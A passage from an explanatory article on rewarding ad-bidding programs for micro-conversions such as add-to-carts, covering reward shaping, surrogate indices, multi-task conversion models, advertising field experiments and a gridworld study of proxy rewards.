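Suppose the program has learned how often each audience fills a cart but not how often those carts lead to sales. Using a guess of $5 per cart, it values a click from A at 0.20 × $5 = $1.00 and one from B at 0.06 × $5 = $0.30. The guess happens to be right for A, where one cart in ten leads to a $50 sale, but it is much too low for B. The bidder therefore starts out favoring A, even though B's clicks are worth more.

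The bidder can correct this as the carts close. On average, a cart from A brings a further $5 in sales and a $5 reversal, so its remaining value is zero. A cart from B brings $25 in sales and the same reversal, so its remaining value is $20. The bidder then correctly values a click from B at 0.06 × ($5 + $20) = $1.50 and one from A at $1.00, as before. With potentials of $5 for A's carts and $25 for B's, it would have valued both correctly as soon as it had the cart rates. To set those potentials, though, the shop would have needed to know what share of each audience's carts lead to sales.

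Potential-based shaping can speed up this kind of learning, which requires a bidder that treats *cart* as a state with its own value. At Meta and Pinterest, the state describes a campaign instead, so the potential would have to be a property of the campaign. One candidate is $5 times the number of open carts. If the campaign starts the day with 10 open carts and ends it with 12, the day's shaping reward is $10 without discounting, however many shoppers came and went in between. When the campaign ends, the shop writes off the remaining carts and the potential returns to zero.

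Even this version would do nothing for Pinterest's program, because Zhou and colleagues set γ to zero. The potential formula then becomes

F = 0 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = −Φ(s)

If there are ten open carts in the morning, the shaping reward is −$50 no matter which of its nine settings the program chooses. New carts affect only Φ(s′), which the formula multiplies by zero. To make the program respond to new carts, the shop would have to reward them directly and give up the guarantee.

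## Can a bidder learn from micro-conversions without being rewarded for them?

A bidder can learn from add-to-carts without being rewarded for them if it uses them only to estimate the probability of a later purchase. In the bidding formula, p is then still the probability of a purchase, whereas it would cover both add-to-carts and purchases if the shop counted add-to-carts as conversions. The bidder therefore has no reason to pay for shoppers who fill carts and never buy, provided it has learned that they never buy.

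### What carts add to an estimate

In Google's clothing example, last week's cart was evidence about the person who filled it. Carts can also improve the estimates for people who have never visited the shop. If every buyer fills a cart first, then

purchases per click = carts per click × purchases per cart

For the stove, this gives 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 for audience A and 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.03 for audience B. But if the shop estimates both factors from the same 100 clicks, the number of carts cancels out, and the result is the purchase rate it already had. Carts help only when the shop can estimate purchases per cart from a larger dataset.

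Suppose audience A arrives through ten search terms, each with 100 clicks, 20 carts and two purchases. A purchase rate estimated from one term's two purchases has an error of about 71%. If carts from all ten terms are equally likely to lead to a sale, the shop can estimate that likelihood from 200 carts and 20 purchases, with an error of about 21%. Multiplying it by each term's own cart rate, which has an error of about 22%, gives a purchase rate for each term with an error of about 31% instead of 71%.

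This works only because the ten terms have the same number of purchases per cart. A shop that pools A with B repeats the error of the $9.62 average. It would predict 3.8 purchases per 100 clicks from A and 1.2 from B, when the true figures are 2 and 3. So a bidder that isn't rewarded for carts can still overpay for them if it predicts purchases badly.

### Google's journey-aware bidding

In late 2025, Google announced that its bidder would start to use additional events in this way. PPC Land's *Google unveils journey aware bidding to optimize full customer paths* quotes Google's first document on the feature, which described a bidder that learns from the campaign's own goal and from "other, non-biddable goals along the user journey". A biddable goal is one the campaign optimises for, so the non-biddable ones include events that advertisers record only for observation. In Search Engine Roundtable's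 *Google Ads Journey Aware Bidding Coming In 2026* (2025), the Google Ads specialist Jyll Saskin Gales compares the feature to using micro-conversions "without actually having to implement micro-conversions".

According to Google's *Journey-aware bidding*, Search campaigns with a Target CPA now learn from every goal, "biddable or not", to improve their predictions. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* gives phone calls, submitted forms and newsletter sign-ups as examples. The campaign still optimises for its biddable goal. If the tent shop sets a target of $40 per purchase, a secondary add-to-cart can therefore change a bid by changing the predicted purchase rate. A primary add-to-cart would also allow the campaign to spend another $40, which a secondary one shouldn't do.

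Google's product page describes the feature as a beta that advertisers enable by importing the necessary conversion actions. Google designed it mainly for businesses that collect leads, and in July 2026 it was also offering them a drag-and-drop tool for mapping the stages from lead to sale. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Lead Journey Mapping* (2026), Google says the map doesn't directly change a campaign's performance in the short term but prepares the account for journey-aware bidding.

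By November 2026, Google had published a help page for the feature under a new name, Search Journey Awareness. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Search Journey Awareness Help Document*, reports that the page describes it as "an improvement to Google Ads Smart Bidding" and notes that it covers only Google Search. Advertisers have no setting to turn it on or off, according to Dobler (2026) in *Google Ads wertet im Smart Bidding die ganze Kundenreise aus*. They can therefore no longer assume that labeling an add-to-cart as secondary keeps it from influencing bids.

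Google has not explained how the extra events affect bids. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* describes predicting a conversion rate before each bid, and the extra events probably affect bids through that prediction. An add-to-cart event could serve as information about the searcher, as an extra training example for the prediction model, or as a stand-in for a sale that may still happen. Google also hasn't said how it handles an event that predicts sales well in one audience and badly in another.

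Google hasn't published any results for journey-aware bidding. Its announcement only gives figures for other features: 27% more unique converting users for a bidding feature, and 66% fewer manual budget changes for a budgeting feature. Because journey-aware bidding has no switch, an advertiser can't easily measure its effect. It would have to withhold the additional events from some comparable accounts and see whether those accounts do worse.

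### Predicting the click, the cart and the purchase together

Researchers at Alibaba have published methods that use early events as training examples. *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) deals with product recommendations in the shopping app Taobao. A standard conversion model learns only from the products that people clicked, about 4% of those shown, but has to make predictions for every product shown. This sample is small, and it is also biased because people click on what already interests them.

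Ma and colleagues train two neural networks together. One predicts the probability of a click, and the other the probability of a purchase after a click. The model multiplies the two:

P(click and purchase) = P(click) × P(purchase | click)

For every product shown, the training program compares the first network's output with whether the person clicked. It also multiplies the two networks' outputs and compares the result with whether the person clicked and bought. It never checks the second network's output directly, so that network learns the purchase rate as the number that, multiplied by the click probability, gives the probability of a click with a purchase. Estimating those two probabilities separately and dividing is unstable because click probabilities are small, and it can produce a purchase rate above 1.

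The two networks also share their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each user and product. Clicks are plentiful, so they help the model learn the embeddings of users and products with few purchases. On a public sample with 3.4 million clicks and 18,000 purchases, the method raised the ranking score for purchases after a click from 66.0 to 68.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Without shared embeddings it reached 68.3, so most of the gain came from training on every product shown. O'Brien and Liu (2021) compared several such designs on app advertising at Twitter in *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction*, and found that clicks improved the prediction of app installs to a similar degree in each.

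Wen, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Entire Space Multi-Task Modeling via Post-Click Behavior Decomposition for Conversion Rate Prediction*, added the add-to-cart. In their Alibaba data, about 1% of clicks led to a purchase and 10% to an add-to-cart, and 12% of the products in carts eventually sold. They group carts with wish lists and split the purchase rate in two:

P(purchase | click) = P(cart | click) × P(purchase | cart) + P(no cart | click) × P(purchase | no cart)

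Here "cart" means a cart or a wish list. The second term covers people who buy without using either, which nobody does in the stove example. Four small networks predict the probability of a click and the three probabilities in the formula: a cart after a click, a purchase after a cart, and a purchase without one. The training program compares the combined predictions for clicks, carts and purchases with what happened to each product shown.

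This training rewards the model for predicting carts accurately, so it gets no extra reward when more people fill carts. If there were 20 carts, predicting 10 or 30 counts as an error. The system can then use the purchase prediction alone to set a bid or rank a product. The model can therefore learn from 2.5 million carts and wish-list entries, 11 times the number of purchases in the data, without being optimized to produce more of them.

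Carts improved the predictions. The ranking score was 0.840 with the method of Ma and colleagues, 0.846 with carts alone, 0.840 with wish lists alone and 0.849 with both. Products on wish lists were more likely to sell (31%, against 12% for carts), but carts were far more common, which is probably why they helped more. In a live test with millions of users for each method, the new model's conversion rate was 3% higher than the older model's.

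That test concerned recommendations, where the order of the products matters most. A bidder also needs the estimates themselves to be accurate, because an estimate that is twice the true value doubles the bid. When purchases are scarce, a joint model may fail to learn that carts from A lead to purchases less often than carts from B, and apply a rate close to the average to both. It can correct this as purchases come in, because it is still trained to predict them.

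*DCMT* (2023) trains on all products shown and adds methods from causal inference. The 2026 Taobao model of purchases and refunds also predicts each stage separately and combines the results. All of these models predict purchases that follow a click, including those that would have happened without the ad.

### Replacing a late outcome with its predicted value

Economists have a related method for outcomes that take years to arrive. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. The first is an older one that contains the early events and the final outcome. From it they estimate

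μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

where Y is the final outcome, S stands for the early events and X for what was known about each person beforehand. This predicted outcome is the surrogate index. The second set comes from a new experiment in which only the early events have happened so far. Athey and colleagues calculate the index for each person in it and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

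Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years, over which the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, Athey and colleagues estimated the index from 13,725 people at three other sites. With the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, their estimate of the nine-year effect was 6.1 points. The programme's benefits faded over time, so the employment effect in those six quarters was nearly twice as large, at 11.7 points. A single quarter of records was not enough, and gave an estimate of only 1.1 points.

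In the stove example, Y is the $50 sale, S is whether the shopper filled a cart, and X is the audience. The index is $5 for a cart from audience A, $25 for a cart from audience B, and zero without a cart. Per 100 clicks, A's 20 carts are worth $100 and B's six carts are worth $150, the same totals as from actual sales.

These totals also vary less by chance. The standard deviation of the difference between two batches of 100 clicks falls from about $112 to about $65, because a cart from A always counts as $5 instead of usually zero and occasionally $50. To show that B is better, the shop would need about 1,300 clicks from each audience instead of 3,800, or six and a half months instead of 19. This assumes the shop already knows the values of $5 and $25. A new shop would have to estimate them from sales it doesn't yet have, but one with several years of records might already know them.

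*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares two ways of using early results to choose which customers to target, with the aim of raising revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice, but a policy that used early results as evidence of long-term revenue, through the surrogate index, did. From the second month on, the effects estimated with the index were also indistinguishable from those measured after 18 months.

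### When the prediction is a valid replacement

The main condition, which Athey and colleagues take from a 1989 paper by the statistician Ross Prentice, is that the action has no further bearing on the outcome once the early events and the other predictors are known. In symbols, with W for the action,

W ⊥ Y | S, X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose the action is the choice between A and B, and the cart is the only predictor. Carts from B lead to sales five times as often as carts from A, so the choice of audience still affects the outcome after the cart, and the condition fails. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) notes that people in the industry also use the term "surrogate index" loosely, for any formula that turns short-run effects into a long-run estimate. The $9.62 average would qualify in that sense, but it doesn't meet Prentice's condition.

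Using the audience as a predictor fixes this failure, but the bidder still makes choices within each audience. Suppose the shop shows audience B a new ad that promises large discounts. Carts rise from six to ten per 100 clicks, and sales stay at three. The index for those clicks then rises to 10 × $25 = $250, although the clicks still bring in $150. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks predict purchases well for informative ads and badly for clickbait. They suggest adding time spent on the website as a second early event, which would probably reduce the error. The tent shop could add the start of checkout for the same reason.

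*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways the condition can fail. An action may affect the outcome through a path that bypasses the early events, as when an ad sends people to a page with a confusing payment form. The early event and the outcome may also share a hidden cause. Adding an item to a cart predicts a sale largely because both come from an intention to buy, but an ad can lead people to fill carts without giving them that intention. In the worst case, the early measure goes up while the outcome goes down, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for data with such hidden causes.

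The older data must also match the new situation, a requirement Athey and colleagues call comparability. Wen and colleagues mention that people sometimes put a product in the cart to wait for a discount. Cart values estimated during a sale will therefore be too high once prices return to normal. Athey and colleagues' third assumption is that the treatment in the experiment was random, or as good as random after adjusting for what was already known about people. A bidder's own records don't automatically satisfy this assumption, because the bidder bids more for some people than for others.

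The shop can't test Prentice's condition until the purchases arrive. It can then check whether the choice of ad or bid still helps predict purchases among people with the same early events and characteristics. Athey and colleagues run a test of this kind on the Riverside data. They recommend collecting indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers can reuse them with more confidence.

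Even an imperfect index can be worth using. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applies the method to 200 experiments at Netflix and concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and shorter tests outweighs the loss of reliability. Errors in the index are a bigger problem for a bidder than for such experiments, because a bidder compares a very large number of possible clicks and spends most on those with the highest predictions. It will therefore tend to favor clicks whose predictions are too high.

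### A wrong potential and a wrong prediction

Potential-based shaping can use the same cart values as the surrogate index, but errors in those values affect the two methods differently. The totals below are per 100 clicks, without discounting, after every cart has closed.

| Value given to a cart from A and from B | Shaping: totals for A and B | Replacement: totals for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $25 (correct) | $100 and $150 | $100 and $150 |
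| $5 and $20 | $100 and $150 | $100 and $120 |
| $7 and $15 | $100 and $150 | $140 and $90 |
| $9.62 and $9.62 | $100 and $150 | $192 and $58 |

With shaping, the reversal cancels any error in the cart values. With replacement, only the predicted value counts, so the error remains. The replacement still ranks B first as long as it values a cart from B at more than 20/6 (about 3.3) times a cart from A. The true ratio is five, so the ranking can tolerate some error, but the bids are more sensitive. If the replacement values a cart from A at $5 and one from B at $20, the bidder would bid 1.2 times as much for a click from B as for one from A, when it should bid 1.5 times as much.

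Shaping cancels the errors only when the carts close, but the surrogate index provides a value before then. A shop can combine the two by using the index's predicted value as the potential. If the predictions were accurate, a bidder that learned before the abandoned carts closed would see about $100 and $150 at every stage, instead of the $190 and $165 possible with a flat $5 credit. The shop would also have to lower a cart's value as it aged without a sale.

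If the predictions are wrong, this bidder still misvalues open carts, but once a cart closes, the shop can compare the prediction with whether a sale occurred. If carts from B that the bidder valued at $25 bring in only $15 on average, it can value later ones lower.

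## What happens in advertising when delivery is optimised for an earlier event?

In the stove example, paying for carts moved the budget to the wrong audience because we chose numbers that made this possible. Field experiments can show whether real campaigns lose sales in a similar way. The largest one optimised delivery for clicks instead of purchases, and a click is an even earlier event than an add-to-cart.

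### Clicks instead of purchases

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) studied what advertisers would lose if websites could no longer report purchases to Meta. For one week in autumn 2021, they ran an experiment on 70,909 live Facebook and Instagram campaigns that optimised for purchases. In each campaign, Meta's system kept targeting likely buyers in one group, which had 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget, and targeted likely clickers in a second group with the same shares.

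In both groups, a random tenth of the people could not see the ad. Comparing their purchases with everyone else's shows how many customers bought because of the ad, which an ordinary conversion count can't measure. With purchases as the goal, the median campaign gained 26.2 of these incremental customers per $1,000, at $38.16 each. The median loss from switching to clicks was 6.2 customers per $1,000, which would raise that cost by 31%, to $49.93.

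Only the goal differed between the two groups. In the click group, Meta's models could still use data about past purchases to predict who would click. The experiment therefore shows the loss from optimising for a different event, separately from the loss from having less information. Clicks replaced purchases entirely in the experiment, whereas the tent shop would count carts and purchases together.

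About 90% of the campaigns did worse when optimised for clicks. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that in the other 10%, Meta's system had been finding people who would have bought anyway when optimising for purchases, and that optimising for clicks reached a wider group. A purchase credited to an ad is only a proxy for a purchase the ad caused, so optimising for an earlier event can occasionally be better for the advertiser.

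The size of the loss depends on which campaigns are included. The table gives median costs per incremental customer, and the figures in the click column come from applying the median loss to the median campaign.

| Campaigns | Goal: purchases | Goal: clicks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% |
| Main sample, buyers in one week six months later | $112.69 | $154.77 | 37% |
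| Advertisers with below-median spending | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% |
| Advertisers with above-median spending | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% |
| Full sample | $74.13 | $92.23 | 24% |
| Full sample plus campaigns without any purchases | $105.00 | $124.14 | 18% |

The main sample contains only campaigns that could expect at least 50 purchases a week, the minimum that Meta recommends for this kind of optimisation. Advice to use micro-conversions is aimed at advertisers below that level. Wernerfelt and colleagues give no separate figure for these smaller advertisers, but the penalty for using clicks falls to 24% when the sample includes them. It falls to 18% when the sample also includes campaigns with no recorded purchases, if these are assumed to have had no incremental customers to lose. Purchases remain the better goal for the median campaign in each of these samples.

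Part of the difference between 31% and 24% may come from how the researchers selected the main sample. They kept only campaigns with at least three purchases in the purchase group, but set no minimum for the click group. Some campaigns will have met the minimum by luck, which makes purchase optimisation look better than it is.

The paper concludes that losing purchase data hurts small advertisers more. This holds for customers lost per $1,000, which would be 17.6 for the median small advertiser and 3.8 for the median large one. But large advertisers' costs would rise more in percentage terms, because small advertisers gain far more customers per dollar to begin with.

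Most of the experiments were very small, and half recorded seven buyers or fewer among the people who could see the purchase-optimised ads. Wernerfelt and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that combines all the results and separates real differences between campaigns from chance. The increase in the raw medians is larger, from $23.63 to $36.69, or 55%.

A single advertiser would struggle to repeat the test. To distinguish 26.2 customers per $1,000 from 20 by the usual statistical standards, it would have to spend about $9,400 on each version, even if it knew exactly who would have bought anyway. The median campaign spent $1,259 in a week, so testing both versions would take about 15 weeks at that rate.

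The experiment has other limits. It used a simpler click-prediction model than Meta's own. In a separate test, the simpler model had a 10% higher cost per purchase, but rerunning the analysis with adjusted costs gave similar results. The data leave out purchases in physical shops and purchases by people who had opted out of tracking. Two of the four authors worked at Meta, which could remove confidential information but had no right to block the findings.

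This experiment is evidence about micro-conversions only by analogy. The loss from optimising for add-to-carts would probably be smaller than the loss from optimising for clicks, because an add-to-cart is much closer to a sale, but the stove example shows that it can be larger. There, a click costs $1 from either audience, so a bidder rewarded for clicks has no reason to prefer A or B, while a bidder rewarded for carts prefers the worse audience. A third group optimised for add-to-carts would have answered the tent shop's question directly, but neither this experiment nor the others below included one.

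### Which early event identifies buyers?

The case for early events is stronger in an older study of banner ads. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues used 58 campaigns from 2011 for well-known brands, from airlines to shoe companies. The data came from an advertising firm, and all four authors held positions at m6d, a company that sells ad targeting.

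For each campaign, the firm showed the ad to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for one to five months. It recorded which of them went on to click, visit chosen pages on the brand's website or make a purchase. Dalessandro and colleagues trained three models per campaign, one for each event. The models' inputs were technical details of the browser and whether it had visited any of 100 popular websites. All three models were then used to rank browsers by how likely they were to buy.

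If a campaign has 100 purchases, a random fifth of the browsers will contain 20 of them on average. The top fifth chosen by each model would contain:

- 18 purchases for the model trained on clicks
- 32 for the model trained on site visits
- 24 for the model trained on purchases

The model trained on clicks predicted purchases no better than chance. The model trained on site visits predicted purchases better than the one trained on purchases, mostly in campaigns where purchases were too rare to learn from. Almost half of the campaigns had fewer than one purchase per million ads shown. The site-visit and purchase models did about equally well where purchases were plentiful.

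This test is more demanding than checking whether visitors often buy. Because the firm chose the browsers at random, the ranking shows how many buyers an advertiser would have reached by advertising only to the top fifth. But in ordinary campaigns, a targeting company picks only about the top 1%, so it relies much more on the model's highest scores. The study also didn't use any of the models to bid, so it can't show how costs would change.

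The result for clicks may depend on the ads. Dalessandro and colleagues suspect that years of judging campaigns by clicks encouraged flashy ads that attract people with no interest in the product. Site visits also mean something different for banner ads than for search ads. Someone who sees a banner may go to the brand's website later without clicking, which suggests real interest. Nearly every click on the tent shop's search ads is a site visit, so the closest equivalent to that later visit might be a product view or a return visit.

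Dalessandro and colleagues argue that site visits would also help find people whom an ad can persuade. This requires estimating each person's chance of buying with the ad and without it, and they expect site visits to be a good proxy for both. But a proxy can rank people correctly on both chances and still rank them wrongly on the difference. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of buying with the ad and 9% without it, while another has 4% with it and 1% without it. The first person ranks higher on both chances, but the ad adds only one percentage point for the first person and three for the second.

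### What an additional visitor or cart is worth

Site visits can be good at identifying buyers even if the extra visits an ad causes are worth less than usual. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) examined this with 432 experiments on Google's display network from the summer of 2015, which reached four million users on average. Each experiment withheld the ad from a random group of users. The ads raised site visits by a median of 17% and conversions by a median of 8%.

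These two medians come from different sets of experiments, so they can't be compared directly. Only 69 experiments had usable figures for both events. In these, a 10% increase in visitors typically came with a 5% to 7% increase in people who converted.

Suppose a shop normally has 1,000 visitors, of whom 20 buy. An ad raises visitors by 10%, to 1,100, and buyers by 6%, to 21.2. The 100 additional visitors bring 1.2 buyers, where the usual rate would give two. If the shop values the additional visits at the usual rate, it overvalues them by two-thirds. The stove shop made the same mistake when it used the pooled value of $9.62 per cart.

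Johnson and colleagues had to leave out extreme results to get a stable average. With all 69 experiments included, the average is negative and too uncertain to be meaningful. They also kept only experiments with a reasonably clear increase in visits, which favours those where chance exaggerated the increase, so the true value of an additional visitor may be somewhat closer to normal. Their "conversions" include sign-ups and searches for a shop's location as well as purchases.

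Some of the additional visits only replaced later ones. In a preliminary analysis of 89 campaigns, Johnson and colleagues found that 32% of the campaigns lost part of their gain in visits during the four weeks after the ads stopped. By then, a bidder rewarded for visits would have received full credit for the additional visits.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Meta experiments that advertisers started between November 2019 and March 2020. Many measured several events, so there were 1,673 results, including 266 for add-to-carts and 409 for purchases. The table groups the results by how close the event is to a sale.

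| Stage | Main events | Median increase due to the ad | Increases clearly different from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Page views, searches | 29% | 76% |
| Middle | Add-to-carts, started checkouts | 18% | 74% |
| Late | Purchases, app launches, registrations | 5% | 60% |

A shop that normally has 100 carts and 20 sales makes one sale for every five carts. If the last two medians applied to it, an ad would add 18 carts but only one sale. This calculation is rough because the medians come from partly different campaigns and each stage mixes several events, with sign-ups, for instance, counted as late events. Some of the additional carts may also have led to sales after the experiment ended. The result agrees in direction with the Google experiments and is the most direct evidence here about carts, but it concerns the effect of showing ads rather than the effect of changing a bidder's goal.

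The last column shows that effects on carts are larger in percentage terms than effects on purchases, so an experiment is more likely to detect effects on the earlier event. Even so, these trials were large, with at least a million people eligible to see the ad and 5,000 conversions among them for each event.

Without an experiment, the increases are very hard to estimate. Gordon and colleagues used two statistical methods to compare people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't, using more than 5,000 facts about each person. The better method gave median estimates of 58% for middle-stage events and 24% for late ones, when the true figures were 18% and 5%. Meta shows ads to people who are already likely to act, and the data didn't include enough of the reasons they were likely to. The error was proportionally larger for late events, so an advertiser who counts only purchases still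 has this problem.

### Turning a biased count into an estimate

The same three researchers later found a better use for ordinary campaign data. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026), they trained a model on 2,226 results from Meta experiments of the same period. The model predicts a campaign's incremental conversions per dollar from information available without an experiment, such as its targeting, spending and conversion rate.

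One input is the number of last-click conversions, counted here as conversions within seven days of a click on the ad. Many advertisers treat this number as the ad's effect. The researchers scored it as a predictor on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every campaign the average.

| Prediction based on | Score |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
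| Model with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| Model with settings and conversion rate | 0.46 |
| The same model with last-click conversions added | 0.85 |
| Model with all inputs | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions are a poor measure of the ad's effect, overstating incremental conversions by a third on average, by a fifth in online retail and by a factor of two in travel. They are still the most valuable addition to the model, which learns how much to correct them for each kind of campaign. Similarly, a bidder can use add-to-carts to predict purchases without optimising for add-to-carts themselves.

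The parallel is only an analogy, because the model predicts the additional carts that a campaign causes and doesn't use carts to predict purchases. It scores 0.92 for middle-stage events as a group, but an advertiser would still need to know how many of the additional carts end in a sale.

Few advertisers could build such a model themselves, because it needs many experiments: the score is 0.37 with 50 experiments and 0.72 with 400. A platform can share its model with advertisers that have never run an experiment, and the score for advertisers that were not in the training data is also 0.72. But when the researchers trained the model only on medium and large advertisers, the score fell to 0.30 for small ones, which are the most likely to need micro-conversions.

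Gordon and colleagues also assume that the relation between the inputs and the true effect stays the same. A model trained on 2019 campaigns scored 0.60 on 2020 campaigns, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on 2020 data. The relation might change even more if bidders began to maximise the model's prediction.

### Rewards for trained bidding programs

Researchers who train a bidding program can design its reward themselves. The 2018 paper *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* replaced the reward for each step because its program spent too much too early. The original reward already matched the advertiser's goal, which was to maximise the total value of everything the program won in a day. The paper uses no discounting, and bidding stops when the budget runs out, so the original rewards for a day add up to that total.

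Suppose the budget buys 10 conversions if the program spends it all in the morning, and 15 if it saves half for the evening. The total rewards are 10 and 15, so saving is the best policy under the original reward. But early in training, every higher bid brings a larger immediate reward, so the program learns to spend in the morning and rarely tries anything else. A program that learned perfectly would avoid this mistake, but it would still send the stove shop's budget to audience A if each cart earned $5.

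The paper's new reward for an action in a given state is the highest total from any day so far on which the program took that action in that state. In the example, spending heavily in the morning earns 10. Saving earns 15 once the program has tried it, so the better choice now has the larger immediate reward.

The paper proves that if every day starts in the same state and nothing is random, a policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the old one. If V is the best possible daily total, no action can earn more than V, so a policy can earn at most T × V in T steps. It earns this much only if every action it takes belongs to some day with total V, and a policy made up of such actions also has the best total under the old reward.

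This guarantee is much narrower than the one for potential-based shaping, which allows for chance. Suppose cautious bidding always brings 10 conversions a day, while aggressive bidding brings 20 on one day in ten and none on the others, an average of two. After one lucky day, aggressive bidding earns a reward of 20 and looks twice as good. The paper calls the auction environment "highly non-stationary", so its theorem doesn't cover the market it was written for. The new reward may still help a program learn, but in a real auction it could change which policy is best.

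More recent research tests bidders on rare conversions without adding earlier events to the reward. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated ad market built from 480,000 recorded bidding sequences of 48 advertisers. In both the dense and sparse versions of the data, the reward is the value of the conversions in each time interval. All the advertisers in the simulation can adjust their bids at the same time, whereas an earlier test on the same data changed only one advertiser's bids and kept the others' historical bids.

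Yang and colleagues compared simple controllers, reinforcement learning and newer methods that generate bidding decisions with the kinds of model used to produce text and images. Their own method, BidFlow, was the best or close to the best in most settings. It did less well on the sparse data when half of the advertisers used a different bidding method, which they describe as a remaining challenge. They also report that CBD, an earlier method that plans a whole sequence of bids at once, brought notable improvements when rewards were sparse.

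These methods try to learn more from the same few conversions without changing the bidder's objective. The comparison between dense and sparse data shows how much harder learning becomes when conversions are rare, but not what an advertiser gains or loses by counting cart additions as conversions to get more data. A simulation could test this by training one copy of a bidder on purchases and another on cart additions, then comparing how many purchases each one brings.

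## What happens when other learning systems are trained on dense proxy rewards?

Researchers outside advertising can test added rewards more directly because they can train many copies of one program and change only the reward. Nodirjon Khabibullaev and Rajat Dandekar did this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, a navigation study whose main comparisons they fixed in advance. They gave their programs the same distance signal in two forms, a plain bonus for progress and a potential-based reward.

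### One distance signal in two forms

The program steers an agent across a small grid from one corner to the opposite one. The way is blocked by a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only the nearby squares, either seven by seven or five by five. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, with a deduction for each step taken, and an episode stops after 324 steps. Each combination of task, view size and reward had ten training runs.

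The plain bonus rewarded every reduction in the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, without penalizing moves away from it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested it in 20 runs with the wider view, and the agent failed to learn its task in all of them. The trained agents went in loops in almost every test episode, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. A direct trip to the goal earns 1 in bonuses and at most 1 for arriving, while episodes that ran out of time earned 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses.

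Discounting was too weak to prevent this. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 per round trip. Repeating that forever gives a discounted return of up to 2.0 at γ = 0.99.

The other agents received potential-based rewards. One potential used the same straight-line distance, and another used the length of the shortest path around the wall or lava. The table shows how often the trained agents reached the goal on new layouts.

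| Task and view | No added reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 100% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 96% | 93% | 68% | Not tested |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 76% | 61% | 93% | 0% |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 71% | 71% | 89% | Not tested |

Putting the straight-line distance into potential form prevented the total failure but didn't speed up learning, and with the narrow view it slowed learning on the wall task. The shortest-path potential did help on the lava task. Agents without an added reward failed there mainly because they never found the gap. In an analysis of five wide-view runs, 88% of their episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest path leads through the gap, whereas the straight line often leads to the barrier. The benefit over no added reward was barely statistically significant with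 the wide view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the narrow one (p = 0.007).

Some of this benefit may come from extra information, because the program that computes the potential uses the full map, which the agent can't see. The study didn't test giving the agent the same information in another way.

### Why learning can change when the optimum doesn't

The theorem concerns the discounted total of a whole episode. A program in training learns from single steps and short stretches, and potential-based shaping can change those a great deal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward for an ordinary step into two parts:

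F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets measures progress. The remaining per-step term depends only on where the agent is after the step. In the study, the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, so with γ = 0.99 an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.01 per step. Over 324 steps this adds up to 3.24, but after discounting it is worth only 0.96, slightly less than the 1 in shaping reward that an agent gets for reaching the goal. The undiscounted rewards therefore make idling look attractive, even though reaching the goal is the better policy.

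This seemed to explain a failure on the wall task. With the narrow view, three of the ten runs that used the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without an added reward did. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones, which turns the per-step reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the per-step term can't be the whole cause. They suggest two other causes but tested neither. The part of the program that estimates future rewards may be unable to work out the potential from such a narrow view, or the automatic rescaling of rewards during training may distort the signal.

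Adding a constant also has a drawback, which Müller and Kudenko had worked out for the general case. Suppose each step has a base reward of −1, γ is 0.99 and the program's initial estimates are all zero. Every action the program tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. Subtracting 100 from the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward for each ordinary step by 1, which removes the problem. But the potential has to be zero when the episode ends, so the last step now earns an extra 100, whether the episode ended well or badly. The optimal policy doesn't change, but early in training the program has a strong incentive to end the episode any way it can.

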